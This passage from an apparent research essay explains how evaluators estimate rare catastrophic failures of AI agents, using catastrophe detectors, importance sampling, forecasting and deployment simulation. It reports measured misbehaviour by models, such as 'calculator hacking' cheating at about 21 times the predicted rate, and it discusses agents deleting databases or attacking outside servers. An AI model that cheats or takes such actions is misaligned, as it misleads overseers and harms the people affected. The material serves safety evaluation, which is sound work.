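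The proposal joins the model to a catastrophe detector, a second network that outputs 1 if the model's action would cause large-scale harm. Researchers choose a distribution of inputs and approximate how the values in the first layer would be distributed, for example with a normal distribution that has the right means and correlations. They work out how the next layer would change this distribution, approximate the result, and repeat these steps until they reach the output. The last distribution gives a probability that the detector outputs 1, even if nobody has found an input that triggers it.

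In the Center's example, a catastrophe requires 20 internal features to be active at once, and each is active on 1% of inputs. If the features are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. This estimate depends heavily on independence, because the probability would be 1% if the same inputs activated all 20 features.

When the Center published the proposal, the proposal's methods had not outperformed importance sampling in experiments, and nobody knew how to build a detector with the required properties. The 2026 estimators described above still use sampling.

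### From single answers to agent runs

Applying the forecast by Jones and colleagues to agents would be expensive. Running 1,000 tasks 100 times each would cost about $17 million at the Zero Energy price. The shortcut of calculating the probability of one fixed sentence would rarely help, because an agent can delete a database through many sequences of commands.

Scoring how close each run came to failure could reduce the number of runs needed. Schwarzer and Niekum do this for a simple agent that has to cross a grid without stepping on rare traps. They score each grid layout by the agent's expected regret, which is how far it falls short of the best possible result on average. They believe this is the first use of the forecasting method outside language models. Their test covers complete runs, but in a far simpler environment than a computer network. They also had to train the agent to make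 its failures easier to forecast, which reduced the squared error of the forecasts by a factor of 14.

A cyber evaluator could similarly score how many of the 32 steps in The Last Ones an agent completes, but would first have to check that the highest scores follow a straight line. If the last step needs a skill that the earlier ones don't, progress on those would be a poor guide to the chance of finishing.

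Importance sampling has one advantage for agents. The probability of a run is a product of the model's probabilities for its actions and the environment's probabilities for its responses. If the environment reacts to the same actions in the same way for both versions of the model, its probabilities cancel in the ratio:

weight = Π p(aₜ | hₜ) / q(aₜ | hₜ)

Here aₜ is the model's output at step t and hₜ is everything in its context at that point. The evaluator therefore doesn't need to know how likely a server was to time out. Angell and colleagues give a formula of this kind for multi-turn conversations but leave testing it to future work.

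Small differences between the two models' token probabilities multiply over a run, so a few runs with huge weights can dominate the estimate. If the original model's probability is 1% higher than the unsafe version's at each of 1,000 tokens, the weight is 1.01^1000, or about 21,000, and agents often write far more than 1,000 tokens. The evaluator also needs the token probabilities, which outside testers usually can't get for commercial models.

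Making failures more common can also be dangerous, as Schwarzer and Niekum warn. An unsafe answer to a test question stays on the evaluator's computer, but an agent steered towards unsafe behaviour takes actions. The incidents of July 2026 showed that test environments can be connected to the real internet by mistake.

Other methods do not use an unsafe model. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model and shift the sampling budget towards partial answers that seem more likely to end in the rare event. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) splits a rare event into a series of more common stages and multiplies their probabilities. For instance, a one-in-a-million event could consist of six stages that each have a one-in-ten chance.

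To continue an agent's run several times from a promising point, an evaluator would have to copy the whole environment, including files, running programs and logins. This is feasible for a sandbox on one machine, but not for a live website that has already received the agent's messages. The copies are also no longer independent if they can communicate.

Much of this research is motivated by agents, but most of its experiments use text. Yang and colleagues give the examples of agents that delete databases or make irreversible payments, then test for events in text written by small language models. Reichherzer and colleagues mention agents whose code is added to software unchanged, but each of their "rollouts" is a short piece of code.

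### Estimates from one scaffold applied to another

A forecast made under one scaffold assumes that runs in deployment come from the same distribution. Even small changes in wording can break this assumption. Angell and colleagues rewrote harmful requests 25 times each without trying to trick the models. For one request, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 was about 1 in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewrite. A scaffold's instructions, tool descriptions and summaries of earlier work also change what the model reads, often much more than these rewrites did.

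In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI compared predictions of this kind with the rates observed after release. The researchers gave a new model the beginnings of real ChatGPT conversations and had it write the next response. They measured how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour occurred and used these rates as predictions for GPT-5.4. Across three releases, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but for GPT-5.4 the predictions were no more accurate overall than assuming the previous model's rates would stay the same.

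The largest error was for a form of cheating called calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause, they reran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment and compared the results with its real behaviour. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the test software and the production software, such as tools that didn't behave realistically. Without these differences, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. An evaluator can therefore test the right model on realistic requests and still get a rate badly wrong because the surrounding software differs.

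Williams and colleagues report promising results from simulating tools for OpenAI's internal agents. Their method makes the test more realistic, but it still relies on counting failures directly, so estimating the rate of very rare ones requires very large samples.

A more basic limit applies if the scaffold makes a failure impossible. If an agent has no internet connection, its elicitation probability for attacking an outside server is exactly 0 on every task. The score −log(−log p) is then minus infinity, so no line can be fitted and extrapolated. If the agent sometimes deletes files, the evaluator can forecast deletions, but these are no evidence of what the agent would do with a connection. A scaffold that only discourages an act leaves a small probability that these methods may be able to amplify or extrapolate.

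Importance sampling has the same limit, but only in one direction. It requires that any run possible in the system of interest is also possible in the system that produces the samples. An evaluator therefore can't use runs from a scaffold without internet access to estimate how often the agent would attack outsiders if it had access. She could in principle reweight runs from a scaffold with access to estimate the rates for both systems, giving every run that attacks an outsider a weight of 0 for the system without access. To cover both systems, she should therefore sample from the less restrictive one, inside a simulated internet.
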